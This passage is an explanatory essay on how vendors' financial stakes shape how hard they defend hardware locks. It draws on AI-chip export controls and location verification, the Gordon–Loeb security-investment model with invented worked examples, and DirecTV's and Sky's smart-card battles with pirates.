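# How vendor incentives affect whether hardware restrictions last

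## What is a hardware lock, and what does defending it involve?

A hardware lock, or hardware restriction, limits what a device's owner can do with it. The limit is built into the device's silicon, its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) or software that the device needs to run. A games console's processor, for example, could run almost any program, but the console starts a game only if the game carries a valid digital signature from the console's maker. Companies have used such locks to protect television subscriptions, game royalties and the prices of their more expensive products, and some US legislators now want the chips that train AI systems to have similar features. Some locks have held for years while others failed quickly, partly because some were better engineered or faced weaker attackers. The vendor's incentives probably matter too, because a company that loses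 money when its lock fails has much more reason to repair it than one that loses nothing or even gains sales.

Four parties matter to any lock. The vendor makes the device and controls how its lock is designed and updated. The beneficiary is whoever gains when the lock holds, which may be the vendor, another company or the public. The owner bought the device, and the attacker tries to defeat the lock. With a game console, the vendor is also the main beneficiary, because it collects a royalty on each game, and the attacker is often an owner who wants to play copied games. Apple's iPhones, by contrast, can be disabled remotely after a theft, as Mulligan (2025) points out in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In that case the owner benefits and the attacker is a thief.

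Hardware locks are hard to defend because the device's owner may also be the attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that work on chip security has mostly aimed to protect users from outsiders who want their data. A lock has to withstand someone who has the device and can take it apart at leisure. The paper borrows a scale from earlier work with three kinds of attacker: those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and do not care who knows. The scale suits AI chips better than consoles, because console attackers are often hobbyists with small budgets who are happy to publish what they find, a combination the scale leaves out.

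### Effort before and after the sale

Enforcement effort is what a vendor spends on a lock in design, monitoring, repair, replacement and legal action. Before the sale, the vendor decides how much engineering time and chip area to give the lock, hires a security team and pays for testing. For AI chips, O'Gara and colleagues recommend layered defences, so that one successful attack does not defeat the whole system, and designs with few components to defend. They also suggest formal verification (mathematical proof that critical code behaves as intended under attack) and routine audits modelled on FIPS, the US government's security standards for cryptographic equipment.

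A hardware lock can require little extra silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed off-switch made of thousands of small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A vendor that spends too little on developing the lock cannot easily make up for it later, because a flaw in the silicon stays in every chip already sold.

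Defending a lock after the sale involves watching for breaks, writing fixes and getting them onto devices whose owners may not want them. Console makers have an advantage because they can require an update for playing online or running new games. If an update can't fix the flaw, the vendor can revise the hardware in future units or replace the broken part. It can also ban altered devices from its services, pay bounties to researchers who report flaws privately, and sue people who sell tools for defeating the lock.

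Companies rarely publish what they spend on any of this, so an outsider has to infer effort from its traces.

| Effort | What an outsider can observe | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Security features in the product as shipped | The vendor may have added a feature for another purpose, or left it switched off |
| Security team | Job advertisements, published research, named executives | A new title costs little |
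| Testing | Certificates, audit reports | A certificate covers only the version the laboratory examined |
| Watching and repair | Days from a public break to a fix, and whether the fix stops the break | Some flaws are easy to fix, and the vendor may have known of the flaw for months |
| Updates | Whether the update is compulsory, and the share of devices running it | Owners who want the lock gone stay offline and drop out of the count |
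| Revised hardware | Date on which units without the flaw go on sale | Vendors also revise hardware to cut costs |
| Bans and bounties | Accounts closed, sums on offer, flaws that qualify | A generous bounty may exclude the lock itself |
| Lawsuits | Court filings, judgments, settlements | A suit can stand in for a technical repair that the vendor does not want to pay for |

The number of days from break to fix is probably the most useful of these, because both dates are usually public. Interpreting it still requires judging how hard the fix was, since thirty days is slow for a small firmware error and very fast for a flaw that requires a new chip.

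### Durability

Durability is how long a lock keeps working, and on what share of devices. Suppose attackers break two locks, each a year after launch. One break requires the owner to open the case and solder in a part, and 95% of devices stay locked. The other requires only a free download, and within a month almost no devices are still locked. The two locks would look equally durable if we compared only the dates they were broken.

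The standard for a successful lock also varies. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue that a check on chip exports has value even if smugglers can evade it, provided evasion costs them enough. Ansari thinks it unrealistic to demand AI hardware that nobody can tamper with, so Ansari's standard is tamper-evidence, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find.

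A hardware lock can have a weak record because the technology did not work or because the vendor did not try very hard to defend it. SGX, an Intel feature, walls off part of a processor's memory so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. Researchers broke it repeatedly, and Ansari treats that history as a warning about how difficult such protection is in practice. Intel sold SGX as a security feature and had good reason to want it sound, so a lack of motive is an unlikely explanation. A different vendor might learn of a break, issue no fix and keep selling the device. Both cases would look the same in a list of broken locks, but they support different forecasts. Another company that uses Intel's technique should expect trouble even if it spends freely, while the neglected lock might have lasted if the design's owner had cared about defending it. Telling the cases apart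 requires locks that differ in the vendor's motive but not in technology or attackers, and there are few clean pairs of this kind.

### AI chips and export controls

AI chips are processors designed to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) adapted for data centres, and Nvidia dominates their design. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these export controls. Chips above the performance thresholds it sets under two classification codes, 3A090 and 4A090, need permission to go to a restricted destination.

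The rules on which chips can be exported change. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the US decision to allow sales to China of the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. A lock that enforces export rules therefore has to enforce rules that may change during the chip's life.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country it was not licensed for. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave two reasons why diversion is easy. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so US police and customs officers seldom have a chance to intercept them. A chip may also pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at any of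 those sales. The law does little to make the designer track the chip through these sales. Under current rules, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless Nvidia has "knowledge" of a plan to divert. However, a company must ask questions when there are warning signs, and it may not deliberately keep itself ignorant.

Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Researchers base their statistical models on just over ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, so the totals depend heavily on assumptions about undiscovered schemes. BIS looks for smuggling using trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to customers abroad, but smugglers can deceive inspectors during those visits. In a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super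 Micro, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real machines had gone to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

### Hardware-enabled mechanisms and location verification

That weakness explains the interest in making the chips do some of the work. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of an AI chip that helps verify or enforce rules about where or how it is used. O'Gara and colleagues discuss four kinds:

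- signed records of what a chip computed, for example how much calculation went into training a model;
- proof of how many chips a cluster connects, or a cap on that number;
- location verification, which checks where a chip is;
- offline licensing, in which a chip does a set amount of work and then stops or slows until its operator obtains a new cryptographic licence.

The last of these is a lock in the full sense, and some commercial products use similar mechanisms. Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, checks the signature on the machine's firmware before the machine starts, and Intel On Demand requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a chip. Location verification fits the term less well, because on its own it leaves the chip running wherever it is and only stops the owner from moving it unnoticed. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would similarly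 require some means of detecting diversion, and its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund. Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act in mid-November 2026, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

The obvious way to locate a chip is GPS, but Mulligan notes that its signals are easy to fake and often do not get through the walls of a data centre. The leading alternative measures delay. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that its owner cannot read. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a fresh message. The chip signs the message with its key and returns it, and the server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip answered, and notes how long the reply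 took. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than

distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2.

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. It can't be in southern China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites Grunewald making the same point about a chip meant for Malaysia, that the check can rule out the chip being farther away than its buyer. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle, and with several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

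Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, which makes a chip look further away than it is. An owner who deliberately slows the replies only widens the area where the chip could be, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the worst. Replies that come back too fast are more worrying. Many systems convert delay into distance using typical internet speeds, which are well below the speed of light, so an unusually direct private line can make a chip look nearer than it is. An owner who extracted the secret key could also let a different chip answer in its place. The method cannot locate a chip until a data centre has installed it and connected it to a network, so it would not detect the loss of a crate in transit.

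Delay checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best according to CSET, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while CAIS Action Fund puts the figure at about 50 miles. Either is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell which side of a nearby border a site is on. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early and influential case for the method from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), accepts less precision than GPS in exchange for a signal that is harder to fake. CSET's researchers compared five ways of locating chips and found that only delay checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks.

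Published cost estimates differ. Avellar and Grunewald give under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, while Ansari, citing the same IAPS research, gives a total of under $1 million over several years. Even the highest figure is small for a chipmaker. Mulligan mentions a smuggling deal of more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million, or roughly $37,000 each. At that price, $12.5 million buys fewer than 350 chips.

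Researchers have built a rudimentary version on the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. Nvidia's monitoring software for data centres was optional when first announced, and customers installed it themselves. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software, now named Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that a new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board. Outsiders can see these signs of effort, but Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The 100,000 GPUs are also less than a quarter of the number smugglers took into China in two years, according to the estimate Tavenner cites.

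## When does a company profit from defending a lock on its own product?

A large chipmaker may not want location checks even though they would cost it very little. A company compares the cost of a security measure with its own benefit, which may be very small if other people bear the harm when the measure fails.

The usual starting point for this comparison is *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which models how much a firm should spend to protect something like a customer list or a website. Gordon and Loeb noted that the same reasoning could apply to other assets, and it fits a hardware lock fairly well.

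### The Gordon–Loeb model

Suppose a firm stands to lose an amount L if its protection fails. In the original model, L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all. Somebody will almost certainly attack the lock on a popular device, so for a hardware lock L is close to the vendor stake, the money the vendor loses if the lock fails. The firm already has some protection, which leaves a probability v that an attack succeeds. It can spend a further amount z, which lowers that probability to S(z). The firm then picks the z that makes

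S(z)L + z

as small as possible. S(z)L is the loss it should expect after spending z, and z is the bill. The model treats a break as all or nothing, but if a lock fails on only some devices, S can stand for the share of devices on which it fails.

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers S, that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The firm is risk-neutral (it cares only about average outcomes) and decides once. It should spend until the last dollar cuts its expected loss by exactly one dollar. It should spend nothing if even the first dollar would save less than a dollar, which happens whenever L is small enough.

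Their best-known result is an upper limit on how much a firm should spend. They considered two families of S, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α (above 0) and β (at least 1) describe how much protection a dollar buys. In both families, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, about 37%, of vL, the loss the firm should expect if it spends nothing more. The best level is often much lower. For example, when β is 1, the limit is 25%.

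In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) proved that the 37% ceiling holds for any S that is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of a break by the same percentage as the dollar before, or by a smaller one. Suppose the firm spends the optimal amount, and let R be the expected loss that remains and u × R the amount spent. At that point, one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. Log-convexity implies that every earlier dollar cut the expected loss by at least that fraction, so the uR dollars together cut it by a factor of at least e^u. The original expected loss was therefore at least R × e^u, and the firm has spent at most u ÷ e^u of it. That fraction is largest when u is 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 37%.

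Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. If a firm can buy independent layers of protection that each stop a fixed share of attacks, it will buy the best-value layers first, so later layers will do less per dollar.

Still, the ceiling fails for some plausible versions of S. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) considered threats that a firm can remove completely if it spends enough, and found cases where the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. With a slightly looser smoothness condition, it can be close to 100%. In those extreme cases, each dollar removes almost as much risk as the one before, so if any spending is worthwhile, the firm should keep spending until the threat is gone. Fixed costs can also push spending above the ceiling, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. For example, a vendor may have to hire a security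 team before it can fix anything.

### A worked example

Take S(z) = 0.8/(z + 1), with money in millions of dollars. A vendor that spends nothing faces an 80% chance of a break. The last dollar saves exactly one dollar when 0.8L/(z + 1)² = 1, so the best spending is

z* = √(0.8L) − 1,

or zero if that is negative. The numbers below are invented and describe no real company.

| Whose stake | L | Best spending | Chance of a break |
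|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor with a large stake | 100 | 7.9 | 9% |
| Vendor with a small stake | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| Vendor that gains 20 from a break | −20 | 0 | 80% |
| The same vendor, facing an expected penalty of 40 | 20 | 3 | 20% |
| Society as a whole | 1,000 | 27.3 | 2.8% |

The vendor with a stake of 100 starts with an expected loss of 80 and spends about 10% of that. The vendor with a stake of 5 starts with an expected loss of 4 and spends 25% of it, the largest share worth spending under this S, but ends up with a far weaker lock. Under this S, the stake has to quadruple to halve the chance of a break.

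The vendor that gains 20 if the lock fails spends nothing on defence, because spending would make that gain less likely. Its lock fails four times in five. A vendor with a stake of 1 would also spend nothing, because defence in this example pays only when the stake is above 1.25. An outsider who sees no effort therefore cannot tell whether a vendor is indifferent or hopes the lock will fail.

An expected penalty of 40 could be a fine of 80 with a 50% chance that the regulator imposes it after a break. After subtracting the 20 that the vendor gains from a break, the net stake is 20, so the vendor spends 3 on defence. An expected penalty of 21 would leave a net stake of only 1, which is too little to make the first dollar of defence worthwhile. The penalty of 40 cuts the expected harm to society from 800 to 200. The best level of spending for society would cut it to about 28, but the expected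 penalty would have to reach 1,020 to make the vendor spend that much.

### Losses that fall on other people

Gordon and Loeb left such outside losses out of their 2002 model and added them in 2015 with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou. The extended model splits the loss into a private part, which the firm bears, and an external part, which falls on customers, other firms or the public. A profit-seeking firm considers only the private part. Someone choosing on behalf of everyone would replace L with the sum of the two and otherwise solve the same problem. Counting the external loss raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss, which is a modified form of the original ceiling.

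If the vendor with a stake of 5 makes a lock whose failure would cost other people 995, it still spends 1, although spending 27.3 would be best for everyone combined. The shortfall of 26.3 is only about 3% of the expected external loss, well within the 2015 ceiling, but 26 times what the vendor spends.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this kind of shortfall "rational underinvestment", because the firm has made no mistake from its own point of view. Its size depends partly on how much of the losses to others the courts make firms pay, which Farrow and Szanton examined through legal cases in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (2016).

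Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, because it assumes risk neutrality, which is unrealistic for anyone facing ruin. They add that a risk-averse decision-maker would spend more. If a lock on AI chips guards against harms as large as its supporters believe, their formula probably understates how much the public should want spent on it.

### Why a company may prefer a weak lock

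Gordon and Loeb only considered firms that lose from a breach, so a negative stake is an addition to their model. A vendor's stake is the sales that a lock protects minus the sales that it prevents. A segmentation lock, for example, stops buyers of a cheap product from using it in place of a more expensive one by the same vendor. If the lock fails, the vendor loses some sales of the expensive product but gains some sales of the cheap one, which has become more useful. A vendor that would lose 10 on the first and gain 30 on the second has a stake of −20. Nvidia's stake in its mining limiter could have been negative, because the miners that the limiter targeted were also buying Nvidia's cards.

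Conner and Rumelt (1991), in *Software Piracy*, showed that a publisher can earn more without copy protection, even when piracy is widespread, and may also charge less. Their argument rests on a network effect, meaning that a program is worth more to each user when more people use it, in this case because a common program takes less effort to learn and customise. Pirates add to the number of users, so they can make the program more valuable to the people who pay.

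According to AcaWiki's *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy*, a summary of a later article, the result holds only if the network effect is strong and protection mostly drives pirates away instead of turning them into buyers. Another invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 buyers paying $100 each, and 500 pirates. Protection would turn 50 of the pirates into buyers and drive away the other 450. If nobody cares how many others use the program, protection raises revenue from $100,000 to $105,000. Now suppose that every 100 users add $5 to the price that buyers will accept. Losing 450 users lowers the price by $22.50, and 1,050 buyers at $77.50 bring in only about $81,000. If protection turned 250 pirates into buyers, with the same network effect, revenue would be about $109,000 and the publisher should protect the program.

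Conner and Rumelt modelled a monopolist, and competition might change the result, so Shy and Thisse (1999), in *A Strategic Approach to Software Protection*, studied two firms with rival programs. In their model, some customers pay because only buyers get technical support, and the rest copy the software if they can. When network effects are very weak, both firms protect their programs. At intermediate strength, only one firm does, and the other earns more. When network effects are strong, neither firm protects its program.

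Shy and Thisse mention that MicroPro dropped copy protection from its word processor WordStar 2000 in 1985 and that Ashton-Tate dropped it from its database program dBase in 1986. The theory shows that tolerating piracy can be profitable, but dropping protection isn't enough to show that this was the motive. MicroPro wanted to end hardware incompatibilities and simplify installation, and a publisher whose protection annoys paying customers has reason to remove it whether or not piracy helps sales.

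A company that wants its lock to fail may still include one for show if having a lock satisfies a regulator, reassures a supplier or placates some of its customers. Suppose the vendor that gains 20 from a break also earns a benefit B from having a lock. A genuine lock costs 1 and cuts the chance of a break from 80% to 40%, which lowers the vendor's expected gain by 8, so the vendor will build it only if B is more than 9. A sham lock that looks the same but stops nobody also costs 1 but doesn't lower the expected gain. The vendor therefore does better with the sham, as long as whoever provides B can't tell the difference.

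### Dropping the assumptions

Real vendors do not know S. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities, and Willemson saw no reason to assume that any real system follows their formulas. The exact figures in the table are therefore unreliable, and the 37% ceiling is at most a rough guide. The ranking by stake is much more reliable. If two vendors face the same S, whatever its shape, and the one with more to lose has the higher chance of a break, at least one of them could do better by copying the other's spending. So when both choose their best level of spending, a larger stake never leads to a weaker lock. A vendor with a zero or negative stake spends nothing under any S that falls with spending.

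But the comparison only works if both vendors face the same S. Suppose each dollar buys a tenth as much protection as before, so that S = 0.8/(0.1z + 1). A vendor with a stake of 100 now spends 18.3 and still faces a 28% chance of a break, which is higher than the 20% for a vendor with a stake of 20 on the lock that was easier to protect. Ranking these two vendors' motives by how well their locks held would therefore give the wrong order. The expected penalty of 40 also loses most of its effect, since the vendor that gains 20 from a break now spends 2.6 in response and leaves a 63% chance of one.

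A vendor may stop defending the lock on a badly flawed device even when it has a lot at stake, because protecting the device would cost too much. Under the formula v^(αz + 1), the best level of spending falls back to zero for very vulnerable systems. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a firm with $400,000 at stake spends nothing once v passes about 0.7.

Vendors also spend over several years and can respond to events, which a model of a one-off decision leaves out. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, rebuilt the model in continuous time. In their version, each attack makes another more likely soon afterwards, so attacks cluster, and protection wears out. The best policy raises spending after a burst of attacks and lets it decline towards the end of the planning period. It beat the best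 constant rate of spending by up to 15% when the firm started with little protection, and by 2.6% when it started with a lot.

Both patterns seem likely for hardware locks, since one published break can draw in other attackers and the maker of an ageing device has less left to protect. A vendor with more at stake still has reason to spend more on defence, because the stake multiplies the value of every break prevented. But the vendor's effort now varies over time, so someone who looks only at a quiet year or the end of a product's life will underestimate how hard the company was willing to defend the lock. Protection that wears out quickly also justifies less spending, which may discourage a vendor from repeatedly patching a lock that attackers keep reopening.

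Attackers in the 2002 model do not react to what the firm does. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) added an attacker who reacts. This attacker can try as often as it likes, pays c for each attempt and gains G if any attempt succeeds. The single gain suits a lock, because an attacker who succeeds once can often publish the method. The attacker gives up when the chance that a single attempt succeeds falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when the gain is many times the cost. They call the spending needed to reach that point the "Price of Deterrence".

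The defender's best choice then tends to be either full deterrence or no spending at all. In one of their examples, each side has $100,000 at stake and an attempt costs $10,000, so the attacker gives up once an attempt has less than about a 9.5% chance of success. The defender should pay for full deterrence if attempts start with a chance of success below roughly 80%, and spend nothing if the chance is higher. In other examples, spending a moderate amount can be best, but a partial improvement may be wasted because a rational attacker tries hardest against systems with moderate security.

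The 37% ceiling does not hold here, because the optimal spending can approach the whole potential loss. The ranking by stake still holds, because the defender still weighs the chance of a break against the cost of defense, and the argument about copying another vendor's spending works just as well when that chance includes the attacker's response. A negative stake still leads to no spending. The effect of a moderate stake is much less certain. If attackers stand to gain 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, deterring them requires attempts to fail about 999 times in 1,000, so a penalty that makes a vendor spend only a little may achieve almost nothing. Ebel and Mitra assume an attacker who compares costs with gains, which a hobbyist who breaks a console for fun may not do.

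The worked example also leaves out reputation, though Gordon and Loeb's model allows the loss to include profits from future sales. The vendor that gains 20 from a break might later lose 30 because partners or governments stop trusting its locks. Its stake would then be 10, so it would spend 1.8 and face a 28% chance of a break. If it counted only immediate sales, it would spend nothing. A vendor may therefore defend a lock even when a break brings in customers. Reputation can also weaken the incentive to defend a lock, since owners who dislike it may think better of a company that lets it lapse.

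Teams within a company also don't always want the same thing. A vendor's security team may want to defend a lock that its sales team would be happy to see fail. Gordon and Loeb list conflicts between senior managers and the head of security among the things they did not model.

Reputation is hard to measure, which makes the model hard to test against real companies. If a vendor vigorously defends a lock that seems to cost it money, a researcher can always say afterwards that it was protecting its reputation. A fair test has to estimate the reputational stake from sales, prices and contracts before looking at what the vendor did.

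## Why did pay-television companies keep replacing broken smart cards?

Pay television suits that kind of test because we can see what an operator stands to lose before anyone breaks its lock. A satellite signal reaches every home in the operator's territory, including those that haven't paid. If people can watch without paying, the operator has little left to sell.

The industry calls the lock conditional access. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of a security textbook, explains how it works. The operator scrambles its broadcast and mixes control messages into it. The subscriber's set-top box passes these messages to a smart card, a plastic card containing a small computer. If the messages show that the subscriber has paid, the card works out a key and gives it to the box, which uses it to unscramble the picture. The keys expire quickly. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control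 Systems* reports that in VideoCrypt, which Sky used in Britain, the card had to produce a new key every 2.5 seconds.

The engineers had planned for the security to be broken. They put the costly unscrambling hardware in the box, which can stay in the home for years, and the secrets in a cheap card that the operator can replace by post. Anderson points out that the economics would be much worse if a break meant replacing every box.

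A break could spread quickly because older systems relied on a single secret (The Register, 2008), and a pirate who extracted it could sell copies to anyone. Kuhn proposed giving each card 10 keys from a pool of 300. If pirates opened 20 cards, the operator would have to replace only 0.08% of the genuine ones. But Kuhn also expected pirates to reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they thought they could make a million dollars from it, and advised operators to plan for replacement when designing the system.

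### Sky, DirecTV and Black Sunday

Sky issued at least three generations of its card in the 1990s, which Kuhn labels P07, P09 and P10. P09 calculated its keys completely differently from P07, so copies of the old card stopped working once Sky switched over. Attackers found ways past P10 too. Sky still had 5.7 million subscribers by March 2002, according to *The pay-TV wars get nasty* (2002), a report on a motor-racing news site.

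DirecTV, the largest satellite operator in the United States, launched in 1994 and was on its fourth generation of cards by 2002. Its longest fight with pirates was over the H card, which came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) reconstructed that fight, largely from pirates' accounts. DirecTV could send new software to its cards by satellite, and at first it broadcast a program that damaged any card with altered code. Pirates learned to keep the program off their cards. DirecTV then began sending a few bytes of new data to every card and instructing its receivers to reject any card that lacked the data, so pirates had to accept each update to keep watching.

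By November 2000, DirecTV had sent 63 updates. Together they formed a program that could permanently disable a pirate card, and DirecTV triggered it on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. Pirates called the day Black Sunday. A pirate website estimated that the signal hit 75% to 80% of hacked cards, according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*, and a DirecTV spokesman called it the company's most successful effort by far.

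The success didn't last. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that hacked versions of the newer HU card were already on sale, and that within months dozens of websites were selling workarounds. Another DirecTV spokesman, Robert Mercer, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that such signals were "a short-term solution" because hackers always found a way around them.

DirecTV also employed a group of former FBI agents to pursue pirates, and it helped the police. In an undercover operation that ended in June 1999, US customs agents sold 3,577 illegal cards with the help of DirecTV and its card supplier, according to the Department of Justice. DirecTV shut those cards down the following month. By early 2001, DirecTV had won judgments of $34 million against an international piracy ring and $19 million in another case, SpaceDaily reported.

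Over the next few years, DirecTV sued thousands of people who had bought equipment for programming smart cards. Critics objected that the equipment had lawful uses. The lawsuits are weaker evidence of DirecTV's effort to stop piracy than its countermeasures are, because settlements can cover much of the cost of suing.

### Did a new card pay for itself?

In 2002 DirecTV turned to a more expensive remedy and began mailing new cards to all of its customers, who numbered more than 10 million. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* put the total at more than 15 million cards over six months. Each card cost less than $10, but DirecTV also had to pay for postage, printing and customer service. Dave Baylor, an executive vice president, expected a bill of "several tens of millions of dollars".

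Suppose the swap cost DirecTV $75 million and each subscription brought in $50 a month. The company would recover the cost in a year if, because of the new card, it gained or kept 125,000 subscribers, a little over 1% of its customers. If half of the revenue went to programming and service, it would need 250,000.

Baylor hoped that some pirates would subscribe, but those subscriptions alone might not have been reason enough to keep replacing cards. Black Sunday cut off more than 200,000 viewers, most of them in Canada, according to Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back*. DirecTV had no licence to operate there, so it could not have sold them subscriptions. One Canadian who wrote to LWN (2001), a Linux news site, claimed to watch pirated DirecTV mainly because Canadian content rules kept US programmes off the air. If the count is right, at most about 100,000 of the viewers were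 in the United States, and some of those would never have paid.

Replacing the cards makes more sense as a way to keep the 10 million paying households from turning to piracy, a risk that a count of existing pirates leaves out. Any of these households could cancel once a reliable pirate card was easy to buy, and losing a few per cent of them would have cost more than the new cards.

Those counts are unreliable anyway. The Register's 2001 report put the number of hacked H cards in the United States in the thousands, while the Los Angeles Business Journal reported that Black Sunday disabled hundreds of thousands. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* gives an estimate of 100,000 but also quotes *Wired*'s figure of tens of thousands. Mercer admitted that DirecTV could not tell whether a particular person was using a hacked card.

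Claims about losses are no more reliable. Pinsent Masons' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless* reported that ITV Digital, a British pay-television service that closed in 2002, said piracy had cost it £100 million. TV Technology's *NDS hits back against BBC over hacking* reported that about 100,000 pirate cards were in use on the service, but doubted that all of their users would otherwise have paid. The claimed loss works out at £1,000 per card, so it could be right only if nearly every pirate would otherwise have subscribed for a long time at a fairly high price.

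Some pirates would have paid something for a subscription, though. The Department of Justice put the black-market price of a DirecTV card at $325 to $425, and people spent that much on a card that might stop working the next month.

Fighting piracy may have slowed DirecTV's subscriber growth in the short run. Its president, Roxanne Austin, listed stronger countermeasures among four reasons to expect subscriber growth to fall by 20% to 25% in 2003, according to Via Satellite's *2003 Marks Dramatic Shift For DBS* (2003). The others were competition, price increases and the closure of DirecTV's internet service. Countermeasures may have slowed growth because some pirates paid for a basic package and used an altered card to get the rest, so they had less reason to keep the package once the card failed. If so, DirecTV was accepting slower growth to defend its lock, which suggests it thought the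 long-term stake was large.

Operators did not replace cards at the first sign of trouble, even with so much at stake. DirecTV spent four years sending countermeasures to the H card. Its rival EchoStar, which ran the Dish Network, replaced more than 9 million cards in 2003, although someone had published details of its security system online in December 2000. The swap cost EchoStar and its card supplier $93 million, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*, or about $10 per card. Waiting is consistent with the Gordon–Loeb model if an earlier swap would have cost more than it saved.

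### Who paid for the replacement cards?

The company that designed a card often wasn't the one that lost subscriptions when pirates copied it. NDS, a British company, supplied cards to both Sky and DirecTV. News Corporation controlled about 97% of the votes in NDS, according to NDS Group's annual report (2005), and also had an interest in Sky, so it bore part of Sky's losses. DirecTV belonged to General Motors when pirates were copying the H card, so News Corporation had no such reason to care about DirecTV's losses.

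DirecTV paid for the 2002 card swap. The break cost it tens of millions of dollars, while its supplier, NDS, earned money from a large replacement order. In the year to June 2003, NDS shipped 19.3 million cards to all its customers, with a large share going to DirecTV for the swap. Its conditional access revenue was $261 million that year and $178 million the next, when most of the DirecTV business had lapsed. The swap was less lucrative than these figures suggest, because NDS gave DirecTV a discount that lowered its profit margin.

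But a supplier with an unhappy customer may lose the next contract. DirecTV's contract with NDS was worth almost $100 million a year, according to TV Technology, and DirecTV let it expire in August 2003 so it could run its own security. Baylor said some things were "so key to our business" that DirecTV wanted the option of providing them itself. DirecTV could then start on a new card without first asking a supplier for changes and negotiating a fee.

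NDS sued DirecTV, accusing it of copying NDS's cards and leaking confidential information to pirate websites to create an excuse for leaving NDS. DirecTV called the suit an attempt to shift the blame for NDS's own failings, WARC reported. TV Technology also mentions an accusation that NDS had developed a way to kill pirate cards and had not made it available to DirecTV. A supplier that did not bear the operator's losses might have held back such a tool, but nobody proved that NDS did, and NDS engineers had worked with DirecTV on the Black Sunday signal.

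DirecTV returned to NDS in March 2004 on different terms. It paid a higher monthly fee for conditional access, and NDS agreed to supply periodic replacement cards as part of the service. A security breach that forced early card replacement would now cost NDS money. NDS warned its investors of this risk, and added that an operator might stop paying fees during a breach or end the contract if NDS failed to fix it.

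The new terms gave the supplier a direct incentive to make cards last. But their effect is hard to isolate, because News Corporation had bought a stake in DirecTV a few months earlier, which would have brought the two companies' interests closer together even under the old terms.

### When a rival's card fails

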